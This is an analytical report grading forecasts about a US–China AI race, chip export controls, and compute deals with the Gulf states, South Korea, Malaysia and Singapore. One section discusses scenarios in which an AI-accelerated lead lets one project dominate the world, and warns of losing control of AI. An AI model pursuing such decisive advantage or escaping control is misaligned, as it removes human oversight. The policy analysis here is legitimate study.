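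### What counts as an arms race

In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a peacetime build-up of weapons in which two states, or two alliances, try to outdo each other because their aims conflict or they fear each other. Later scholars added that the build-up must be unusually fast and must result from the rivalry itself.

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had already turned the idea into an equation. If *x* is one state's effort and *y* is its rival's, then

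rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly the state reacts to its rival, *a* is how strongly its own costs hold it back, and *g* covers every other reason it has to build. The rival has an equation of the same form. In an arms race, *k* is above zero on both sides. If two countries ignored each other but had strong reasons of their own to build, such as profit, spending would still rise sharply in both, and a graph of it would look like an arms race. AI companies' spending is therefore weak evidence of an arms race between the two countries. Google would keep building data centres to compete with OpenAI even if China had no AI industry.

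Four kinds of evidence, all with counterparts in the nuclear race of the late 1940s, would point to an arms race in AI: state-run projects to build frontier models, public spending that rises on each side to match the other, secrecy, and refusal to accept mutual limits.

### Projects, money and secrecy

Neither government has announced a project to train a frontier model. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the proposal as a sign of how firmly Americans had come to believe in a race. Congress never created the programme.

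American AI spending is overwhelmingly private. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and their equipment. Federal spending on non-defence AI research stayed in the low billions, far below the $32 billion that the AI commission wanted by 2026.

The Chinese state pays for much more. In June 2025 Bank of America forecast that Chinese AI investment would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with 400 billion, or around 60 percent, coming from the government. But the Chinese total, public and private, was about a quarter or less of what the four American companies invested. Beijing may well be spending as much as it can afford, but the two governments' budgets clearly don't match.

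Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear race on either side. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was building a bomb because American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. By contrast, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish their models' weights along with long technical papers. There are some signs of change. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public, though that was a company's decision about a model that was dangerously good at hacking.

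### What Washington did in the name of the race

Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration called its 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. These slogans affect the grade because officials used them to argue against precautions. When Trump replaced Biden's AI policy in January 2025, he presented safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that regulation would cause the United States to lose the race to China. The ban did not become law.

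Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its believers think that moving a month faster does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight. Abiri finds that officials and AI companies talk this way, particularly in the United States and China. It is harder to show that this reasoning changed what they did. AI companies wanted fewer rules anyway, and a Republican administration might have cut those rules even if China had never released a language model.

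The arms-race label fits military policy better. The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. Its January 2026 AI strategy described military AI as a race and moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The next month, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Chinese army units were also buying AI, and Reuters found several 2025 tenders for DeepSeek's models. But Webb and the AI commission meant a race in AI as a whole, and military contracts are a small part of that.

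Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, including for the H200. This policy doesn't fit an arms race at all. During its arms race with the Soviet Union, the United States did not sell the Soviets equipment for enriching uranium.

### "AI Plus" and what Beijing wants

China's main AI policy since ChatGPT is the "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council set out in August 2025. It calls for AI throughout research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its headline targets are for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices with AI built in by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. AGI is not among its goals. When Xi Jinping addressed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025, he stressed practical applications and self-reliance.

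The heads of Chinese AI companies talk differently. Liang Wenfeng has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive made AGI his company's primary objective in 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies that now aim for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

China also kept its precautions. Since 2023 a company has needed a government security review before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and since September 2025 it has had to label AI-generated content. Many of these rules do more to protect the party's control of information than to protect people from dangerous AI. Still, a government that thought a lead of a few months could be decisive would probably have suspended them.

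### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A standing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
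| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that humans should be involved in major military decisions, according to the US side |

Anthropic's Mythos helped bring about the first agreement. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first treated the model as American hype, then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That worry gave Beijing its own reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication.

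Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first talks under Trump took place shortly before the September summit, while he was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. Both governments then confirmed the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

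The agreements lack detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's State Council used "AI" throughout its announcement of the same dialogue, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

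The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is a statement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that both leaders want a human involved before any major military operation, which is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports only that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and doesn't mention a military agreement. Bessent also said American companies had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The American rule on rented chips took effect the day the presidents met.

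None of the three meetings limited how capable an AI system either country may build. Trump opposed global AI rules outright in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi sounded keener on coordination, but he didn't publicly offer to restrain Chinese developers, and China has an obvious interest in slowing the United States because it is half a year behind.

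The US–China talks are weak evidence against an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years afterwards.

### Is China racing towards AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about arms-race talk in 2018, now argues that the idea of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and largely agree. They find that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

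The best evidence for this view is that Beijing refused the H200 while Chinese companies badly needed chips. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would have taken every chip it could get.

People who think China is racing can answer that the refusal makes sense in a long race. Falling behind for a few years may be worthwhile if it lets China build a chip industry that nobody can cut off, and Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad in the meantime. This is a good answer, but it changes the claim, because a government that can wait until the 2030s for its chips isn't rushing to build AGI.

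Their own evidence includes company founders' open statements that AGI is the goal, and the state's large share of investment. The Politburo also called for attention to general AI as early as April 2023. Chinese commentators often describe a race too. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times, they attributed the American wish for talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

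The sceptics reply that a founder's ambition isn't state policy. Sam Altman wanted to build AGI for years without the US government making it a national project. The text of China's AI Plus plan also supports the sceptics, because it doesn't mention AGI, and a plan meant to mobilise the country for AGI presumably would.

A more careful version of the racing view holds that China will race once its leaders see what is at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the contest could look very different "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised. Rendall and colleagues accept that this could happen but blame the race story itself, which may convince Beijing that it has no choice but to race. In Richardson's terms, both camps think China's *k*, the strength of its response to a rival's buildup, could rise, but they disagree about whether American restraint would keep it low.

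Mythos was a small test, because it was an American capability that frightened Chinese officials. They responded by supporting safety talks while pushing companies to deploy AI agents faster, which Lee calls the central tension in China's AI policy. They announced no crash programme. There could be a secret one, but a project big enough to matter would take a large share of China's scarce chips and draw thousands of engineers away from companies that publish their work. Still, eight months is a short time for a government to change course.

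On the public evidence, China isn't racing towards AGI as a matter of state policy. But the race is not wholly a Western story, because Beijing set itself the goal of leading the world in AI in 2017 and reacts strongly to American moves on chips. The United States restricted chips, China then restricted critical minerals and pushed its companies towards domestic suppliers, and Washington tightened its rules again. In DigiChina, Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, describes a cycle in which every control invites retaliation. The current truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

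The arms-race claim counts as correct if each government repeatedly sped up, or dropped precautions, because of the other. Washington did both and said China was the reason. Beijing sped up its chip industry because of Washington, but it kept its AI rules and never announced a project to reach AGI first. The claim therefore held in part. It fits chips and military AI much better than frontier models, which are what most people mean by an AI race.

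### How a small lead could become decisive

The decisive-lead claim is about what happens if someone wins. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave it its best-known form. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is far enough ahead to achieve complete world domination. Amadori and colleagues divide the argument into three steps:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research, so progress speeds up and the leader pulls away.
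2. The leader uses its AI to develop superior weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks or missile defences that work.
3. The leader uses those weapons, or the threat of them, to stop every rival AI project for good.

The first step doesn't require the lead to grow in months. If a follower takes the same path as the leader, six months later, and capability doubles every year, the leader is always 2^(6/12), or 1.4, times as capable as the follower. If AI researchers speed up progress until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 2⁶, or 64, times as capable. This is why Aschenbrenner thought a lead of mere months could be decisive.

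How much AI would speed up research depends on the parts it can't speed up. Suppose that 80 percent of the work is thinking and programming, which AI does a hundred times faster, and the other 20 percent is waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Research as a whole would then go 4.8 times as fast (1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100)). A six-month lead would equal about 29 months of progress at today's pace. That is about 34 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and Kimi K3, which came out more than three years apart.

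A country with that lead would have a huge advantage in hacking and probably in weapons research, but it might still be unable to disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would work even against a superintelligence.

The leader could also pull further ahead in months if it had more chips for its AI researchers, or if it stopped releasing its best models, so that rivals could no longer distil or study them.

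### Bostrom's technology races

Bostrom compiled a table of earlier technology races between states to judge how long a lead in AI might last. The years below are from his table and cover the first two countries in each race. The shorter lags come from the dates of the tests and flights.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
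| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | About a year |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

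China's lag in AI, roughly six months, is shorter than four of the lags Bostrom lists and longer than two. Those lags, like the one in AI, depend on what counts as catching up. The first American in space made only a suborbital flight, and the United States did not put a person in orbit until ten months after the Soviet Union had. The Soviet fusion device of 1953 was a limited design, and the Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage bomb until 1955. Bostrom puts the United States first in intercontinental missiles, but that is true only of missiles ready for use, because the Soviet Union was the first to test one, in 1957.

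None of these leads proved decisive, not even the four years when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. But it had only about 50 of them in mid-1948, and the Soviet Union had spies in the American programme. Bostrom also doubted that history was a good guide. He argued that a government holding such a weapon hesitates for moral reasons and because it can't be sure of winning, while an AI system might not hesitate.

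Bostrom's conclusion about whether one project would gain a decisive lead depended on how quickly AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence. If that takes days or weeks, a rival six months behind has no time to catch up. If it takes decades, a six-month gap hardly matters, and several projects will reach superintelligence at about the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible, and many of the people now arguing about chip controls expect a transition of about that length.

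### The argument in 2026

Rhodium Group calls this the fundamental question behind American chip policy. AI companies already use AI to write code and use chips more efficiently. "Full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, isn't possible yet but may be getting close. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls expect it to arrive within months and give the leader a lasting advantage. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, treats it as one more step in the ordinary development of AI. Both positions suit their holders' business interests.

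Anthropic made a similar prediction in a 2023 pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote. It said the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. This already looks wrong for the 2025 models. Kimi K3 matched OpenAI's best model of December 2025 in about seven months, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held the top score at some point since late 2024. The forecast could still come true for the models of late 2026.

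Abiri argues the opposite, that AI leads vanish too quickly to be worth any sacrifice. His main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. As explained earlier, such percentages are a poor measure of how far behind a country is. But the lag measured in months also supports him, since no American lead over China has lasted longer than about 14 months.

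Human researchers did most of the work behind all these leads, but the decisive-lead argument is about what happens once they no longer do. Abiri's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's lead is decisive, but only a weak objection to Anthropic's argument. Anthropic has no example of a lead that grew because AI was doing the research. The closest case is Mythos Preview, which on current trends Chinese developers will take nine to eleven months to match, instead of the usual seven, though that might only show that Anthropic had an unusually good year.

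Even a false belief in a decisive lead could be dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that officials who feared losing the race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI altogether. This is the high-enmity case in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. Schmidt was less worried in 2017, when he told a Washington audience that Chinese progress didn't have to mean an arms race.

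### Grading both claims

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The two governments drive AI development against each other (Webb, Allison and Schmidt, the AI commission) | Held in part |
| The race is mostly between companies, to put AI to use (Lee) | Held in part |
| Talk of an arms race weakens precautions (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh) | Held in part |
| Rival teams cut safety as they race (Armstrong and co-authors) | Not gradeable: the teams are not governments |
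| The first nation to harness AI gains a decisive military advantage for many years (Esper, as Allison and Schmidt quote him) | Unresolved |
| A company with the first very advanced AI ends up in control of the world (Tegmark) | Unresolved |
| AI gives "significant first-mover advantages" (the AI commission) | Not gradeable: no measure |

Lee came closest to describing the kind of race that followed, since companies still do most of the competing and Beijing cares most about AI adoption. He gets only partial credit because he gave governments so small a role, and the US government went on to restrict China's access to chips. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also get partial credit because American officials did use the race to argue against safeguards, though nobody has shown that developers became less careful as a result.

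Esper's and Tegmark's claims are unresolved because both depend on AI that can do the research without people, and nobody has that yet. Neither claim has a deadline, and the companies involved think such AI could exist soon. The first evidence would probably come from the measured lag between American and Chinese models. If an American company hands nearly all its research to AI and Chinese developers still match its models about seven months later, the decisive-lead claim will look doubtful. If the lag instead grows with each new model, the claim will look much stronger.

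## Testing the two-bloc claim: compute deals with third countries

In 2018 Kai-Fu Lee thought Chinese companies were more likely than American ones to win the Middle East's AI market. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. Lee was wrong about the winner, but a deal on those terms still looks a lot like the world he described, where other countries depend on either the United States or China.

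The US AI commission and Amy Webb gave other countries a slightly larger role, as possible members of a democratic alliance. Only two of the older texts broke with the pattern. Khan and Flynn's plan for chip controls needed Dutch and Japanese consent, and in Ackerman and Stavridis's novel, India ends the war.

The claim counts as correct if most third countries deal with only one side and have little say over the terms. A country can meet the first condition but not the second if it buys everything from American companies but negotiates hard over the terms. Middle powers are the most likely to do this, since they have enough money, energy, chip technology or market size to negotiate over AI.

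### What the toolmakers could refuse

The American rule of October 2022 stopped American companies from equipping China's advanced chip factories, but ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still sell most of their machines to those factories. Washington therefore had to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and the three reached an understanding in January 2023 that they never published. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect on 23 July. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American rule, and covered ASML's better immersion machines, which project deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese regulation named China.

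Chinese factories stocked up during those months, and their share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

The United States sometimes acted without waiting for its allies. In October 2023 it claimed control over some older ASML machines because they contain American parts. The Dutch government responded in September 2024 by requiring its own licence for the same machines, which returned the decision to the Netherlands. In December 2024 the United States extended its law to foreign-made chipmaking tools, exempting Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

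The two toolmaking countries wrote their own rules but did much of what Washington wanted. They also bore some of China's retaliation. Three days after the Dutch government published its regulation, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, would require licences.

South Korea and Taiwan control equally important links in the chip supply chain but have had less freedom. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that run on American tools. In 2023, the Commerce Department gave them open-ended permission to supply those factories. It cancelled that permission in August 2025 and then replaced it with yearly permits. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. In a trade deal of January 2026, Washington lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent, and Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United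 States. Some of that money will pay for chip factories there, which will slightly reduce American dependence on Taiwan.

### A rule for the whole world

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to set terms for every country's access to advanced AI with its "AI diffusion" rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while letting buyers who accepted security conditions have the best chips and models.

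| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea | Almost unlimited |
| 2 | Most of the world, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Malaysia, India, Israel and Poland | A cap for each country, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Practically none |

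The basic cap for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP, the US government's measure of processing power, for the three years to the end of 2027. That is about 50,000 H100 chips, at roughly 15,800 TPP each. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Approved cloud companies could exceed the cap, but American ones had to keep at least half their compute in the United States.

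The diffusion rule matched the two-bloc claim about as closely as a regulation can. It also shows that in January 2025 Washington gave more weight to leverage over the chip supply chain than to money and energy. The rule put all four countries with that leverage in the top tier and the Gulf states, which had money and energy, in the second. Nvidia and Oracle, which wanted to sell to the second tier, warned that buyers there would turn to Chinese suppliers.

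Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Chinese-owned companies in third countries still needed licences under an older requirement. However, Quartz (2026) reports that some Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia may have bought chips without licences after the announcement. On 15 May, Trump was in Abu Dhabi to unveil the first of the deals that replaced the rule.

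### The UAE–US AI campus

The planned campus would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it and run it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother.

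The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents it as part of a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". The aims of sovereignty and coordination conflict, and the terms of the deal mostly favour coordination.

The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. It is to match every dollar it spends in Abu Dhabi with a dollar for AI infrastructure in the United States (Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025)). The first gigawatt costs about $30 billion, so if the UAE paid for all of it, it would have to invest the same amount in the United States. The UAE supplies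 the land, the energy and much of the money, but the campus's compute is for big American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments are to tighten the checks on who rents it.

In return, the UAE may buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year under the May agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the share available to G42, Oracle or both at 100,000 a year.

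The chips still needed licences, which came slowly. The first under the deal, in October 2025, went to American customers such as Oracle and covered several billion dollars' worth of chips (Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025)). G42 had to wait until 19 November, when the Commerce Department allowed it and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42 (2025) described the approval as the move "from planning to deployment".

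The licence was a small move. Soliman (2026) estimates in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that a gigawatt takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 chips are enough for 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the planned campus. Soliman, who supports the deals, argues that the licence matters more as a precedent. He also wants the department to publish its security requirements so that investors know what they have to meet.

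The next table separates what the two governments announced from what exists.

| Item | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | 5 GW | Announced; the layout is under review |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | Partly under construction; Epoch AI expects it in January 2028 |
| First two buildings | 200 MW | Construction finished, according to the builder |
| Chips the UAE may buy | Up to 500,000 a year | Agreed, subject to licences |
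| Chips for G42 itself | Up to 35,000 | Licensed |
| Chips in the country for the campus | Number not public | First batch delivered by June 2026 |
| Power in use | 0 MW | Epoch AI's entry of 18 November |

In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, promised that the first 200 megawatts of the UAE–US AI campus would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). The UAE's embassy in Washington announced the first chip delivery in June 2026, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. News that the two buildings were complete came only on 8 December 2026 (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026) describes this as a construction milestone, which doesn't mean that the data centre is working. Epoch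 AI's figure of zero doesn't prove that nothing was running, because its latest satellite picture was a year old. The project is at least two months behind the December 2025 schedule, a fairly short delay for a project this size.

The rest of the campus is much less certain. Iran began firing missiles and drones at the Gulf states in early 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources said the UAE would probably spread the later phases over several sites, perhaps some of them underground. G42 replied that work was going as planned. Cheap energy and empty land had attracted AI companies to the Gulf, but the war showed that data centres there were at risk of attack.

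American companies already had chips in the UAE. Under Biden-era licences, Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and in September 2025 it got permission for 60,400 more. If Microsoft measures processing power as the US government does, the total equals about 26,000 H100s. Microsoft had also bought $1.5 billion of G42's shares and signed a binding agreement with it on cybersecurity, export controls and customer checks. G42 had been moving away from Chinese suppliers since at least 2023, so the 2025 deal partly confirmed a choice it had already made.

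Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of the UAE project to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, five times the diffusion rule's basic cap for the whole country. The rule would not necessarily have stopped the project, because approved American companies could have exceeded that cap, and Trump disliked the rule regardless of the deal. Still, Poland was in the same tier and got nothing comparable, which suggests that the UAE's money and energy helped it get a better deal.

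### Saudi Arabia and South Korea

Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has an even wider gap between plans and chips. It plans more than 6 gigawatts and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) (roughly, "Gulf data-centre projects press ahead despite the risks of war"). At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 83 megawatts, before any borrowing.

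That is almost exactly the size of the plan Humain announced with Nvidia in October 2026. The plan was for 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Most of the capacity would therefore be in Saudi Arabia but serve an American customer.

South Korea's October 2025 deal with Nvidia gives the buyers more control. The government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai would each get up to 50,000 chips, and the internet company Naver 60,000. The total of 260,000 is also only an announced figure, and deliveries will take years, but Korean organisations would own the chips and decide who uses them. South Korea had been in the diffusion rule's top tier, and Nvidia can't build its accelerators without the kind of memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make. A country that supplies something Nvidia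 needs can apparently get chips on better terms than a country that offers only money. The Korean buyers will still depend on an American company for the chips and on the US government to allow the sales.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia and Singapore have a third kind of leverage, because chips and computing time pass through them. In the financial year to January 2025, Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but less than 2 percent of its shipments, because companies used Singapore to handle invoices and sent the hardware elsewhere. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has the land and power for data centres that Singapore lacks, and many of the data centres' customers are Chinese.

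American officials can't inspect every server in Southeast Asia, so they need local customs officers to help stop smuggling. That should give both countries bargaining power. They have cooperated, for example through Malaysia's requirement since July 2025 of a permit to send American AI chips onward, but the two countries haven't received much in return.

Malaysia also briefly tried to use Chinese chips. On 19 May 2025, a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would be the first country to run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them by 2026. Less than a week earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. The deputy minister's office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry later distanced the government from the project.

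Singapore's experience in November 2026 was worse in one respect, because it had just publicly cooperated. By 16 November it had signed a new American-led declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. On 19 November a new US chip rule took effect, which requires licences for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Rhodium Group describes all five as having a high risk of diversion. A Singaporean data-centre company may now have to wait for a licence when an American competitor in Singapore does not.

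### Pax Silica

The declaration came from Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate "trusted" supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Ten countries signed it in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

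This group of ten only partly matches the American bloc that the older scenarios predicted. It does not include the Netherlands, which makes the most important chipmaking machines, or Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. Two of its members, India and the UAE, also belong to BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China. The AI commission had imagined a coalition of democracies, but Washington took in two Gulf monarchies because they had money and gas.

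American policy towards these partners has also been erratic. In under two years it moved from a worldwide formula to separate deals and then to a loose grouping, and it has covered AI models as well as chips. In 2026 the United States curbed foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Jacob Helberg, the official behind Pax Silica, defended the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe (The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026)). The curbs were brief, but any government planning to run its hospitals or tax office on an American model will have noticed. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had still not decided that July how tightly to control access to the best American models or how to get more countries to adopt American AI, two aims that are hard to combine.

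### What China offers

China's best offer to third countries is its open-weight models. Anyone can download them for free and nobody can switch them off, so a promise to cut ties with Chinese companies does little to stop their use. In September 2025, four months after the UAE's deal with Washington, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two months later, Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as a base for its Southeast Asian language model, for which it had previously used Meta's Llama. Both countries later signed the San Francisco Declaration.

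Huawei's hardware is a much weaker offer. According to press reports from July 2025, the company approached buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but could offer only a few thousand of an older Ascend chip. Few Chinese chips were available to second-tier countries in 2025 and 2026. This may change if Chinese production grows, which would make Nvidia's old warning about these countries turning to Chinese suppliers more serious.

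The third part of China's offer is diplomatic. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Governments can support such initiatives without giving anything up, so their support is poor evidence of a Chinese bloc, though it does show that many of them would like a choice.

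### Bargaining power and dependence

The strongest evidence for the two-bloc claim is that the large compute deals run on American chips, and most of them serve American cloud or AI companies. The US government uses licences to control how many chips arrive, and in Abu Dhabi it also helps decide who may use them. The strongest evidence against the claim is that the countries that make chipmaking equipment delayed and weakened American policy, and that countries in the American camp keep building on Chinese AI models.

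The hosts' bargaining position may also weaken with time. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain, in which a host country gains bargaining power once a foreign company has built a mine there, because the company can't take the mine away. In the Gulf deals, though, the host puts up much of the money, and the UAE can't move its buildings and power stations. The chips inside them will be out of date in a few years, and each new generation will need new licences from an American government that has changed its policy twice since the start of 2025. The one thing the UAE can hold back is the investment it promised in the United States.

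A host would be independent if it could lose either supplier and keep its data centres useful. Outsiders could see signs of this if the country decided for itself who rents its compute, ran much of its work on chips that Washington doesn't license, or refused an American demand and still got its next shipment. No host has clearly done any of these on a large scale. The Netherlands comes closest to refusing an American demand, because it made Washington wait for most of a year and still sells China many chipmaking machines, but it did so as a supplier. South Korea has its own chip designers and model developers but still orders Nvidia chips by the hundred thousand.

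### Grading the two-bloc claim

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Other countries are "left to pick up the scraps" (Lee) | Failed |
| Chinese companies have the better chance in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East (Lee) | Held in part |
| Democracies line up behind the United States (the AI commission) | Held in part |
| Chip controls need Dutch and Japanese consent (Khan and Flynn) | Held |
| A country outside both camps comes out strongest (Ackerman and Stavridis) | Unresolved: the novel is set in 2034 |
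| Most third countries deal with one side only and have little say over terms | Held in part |

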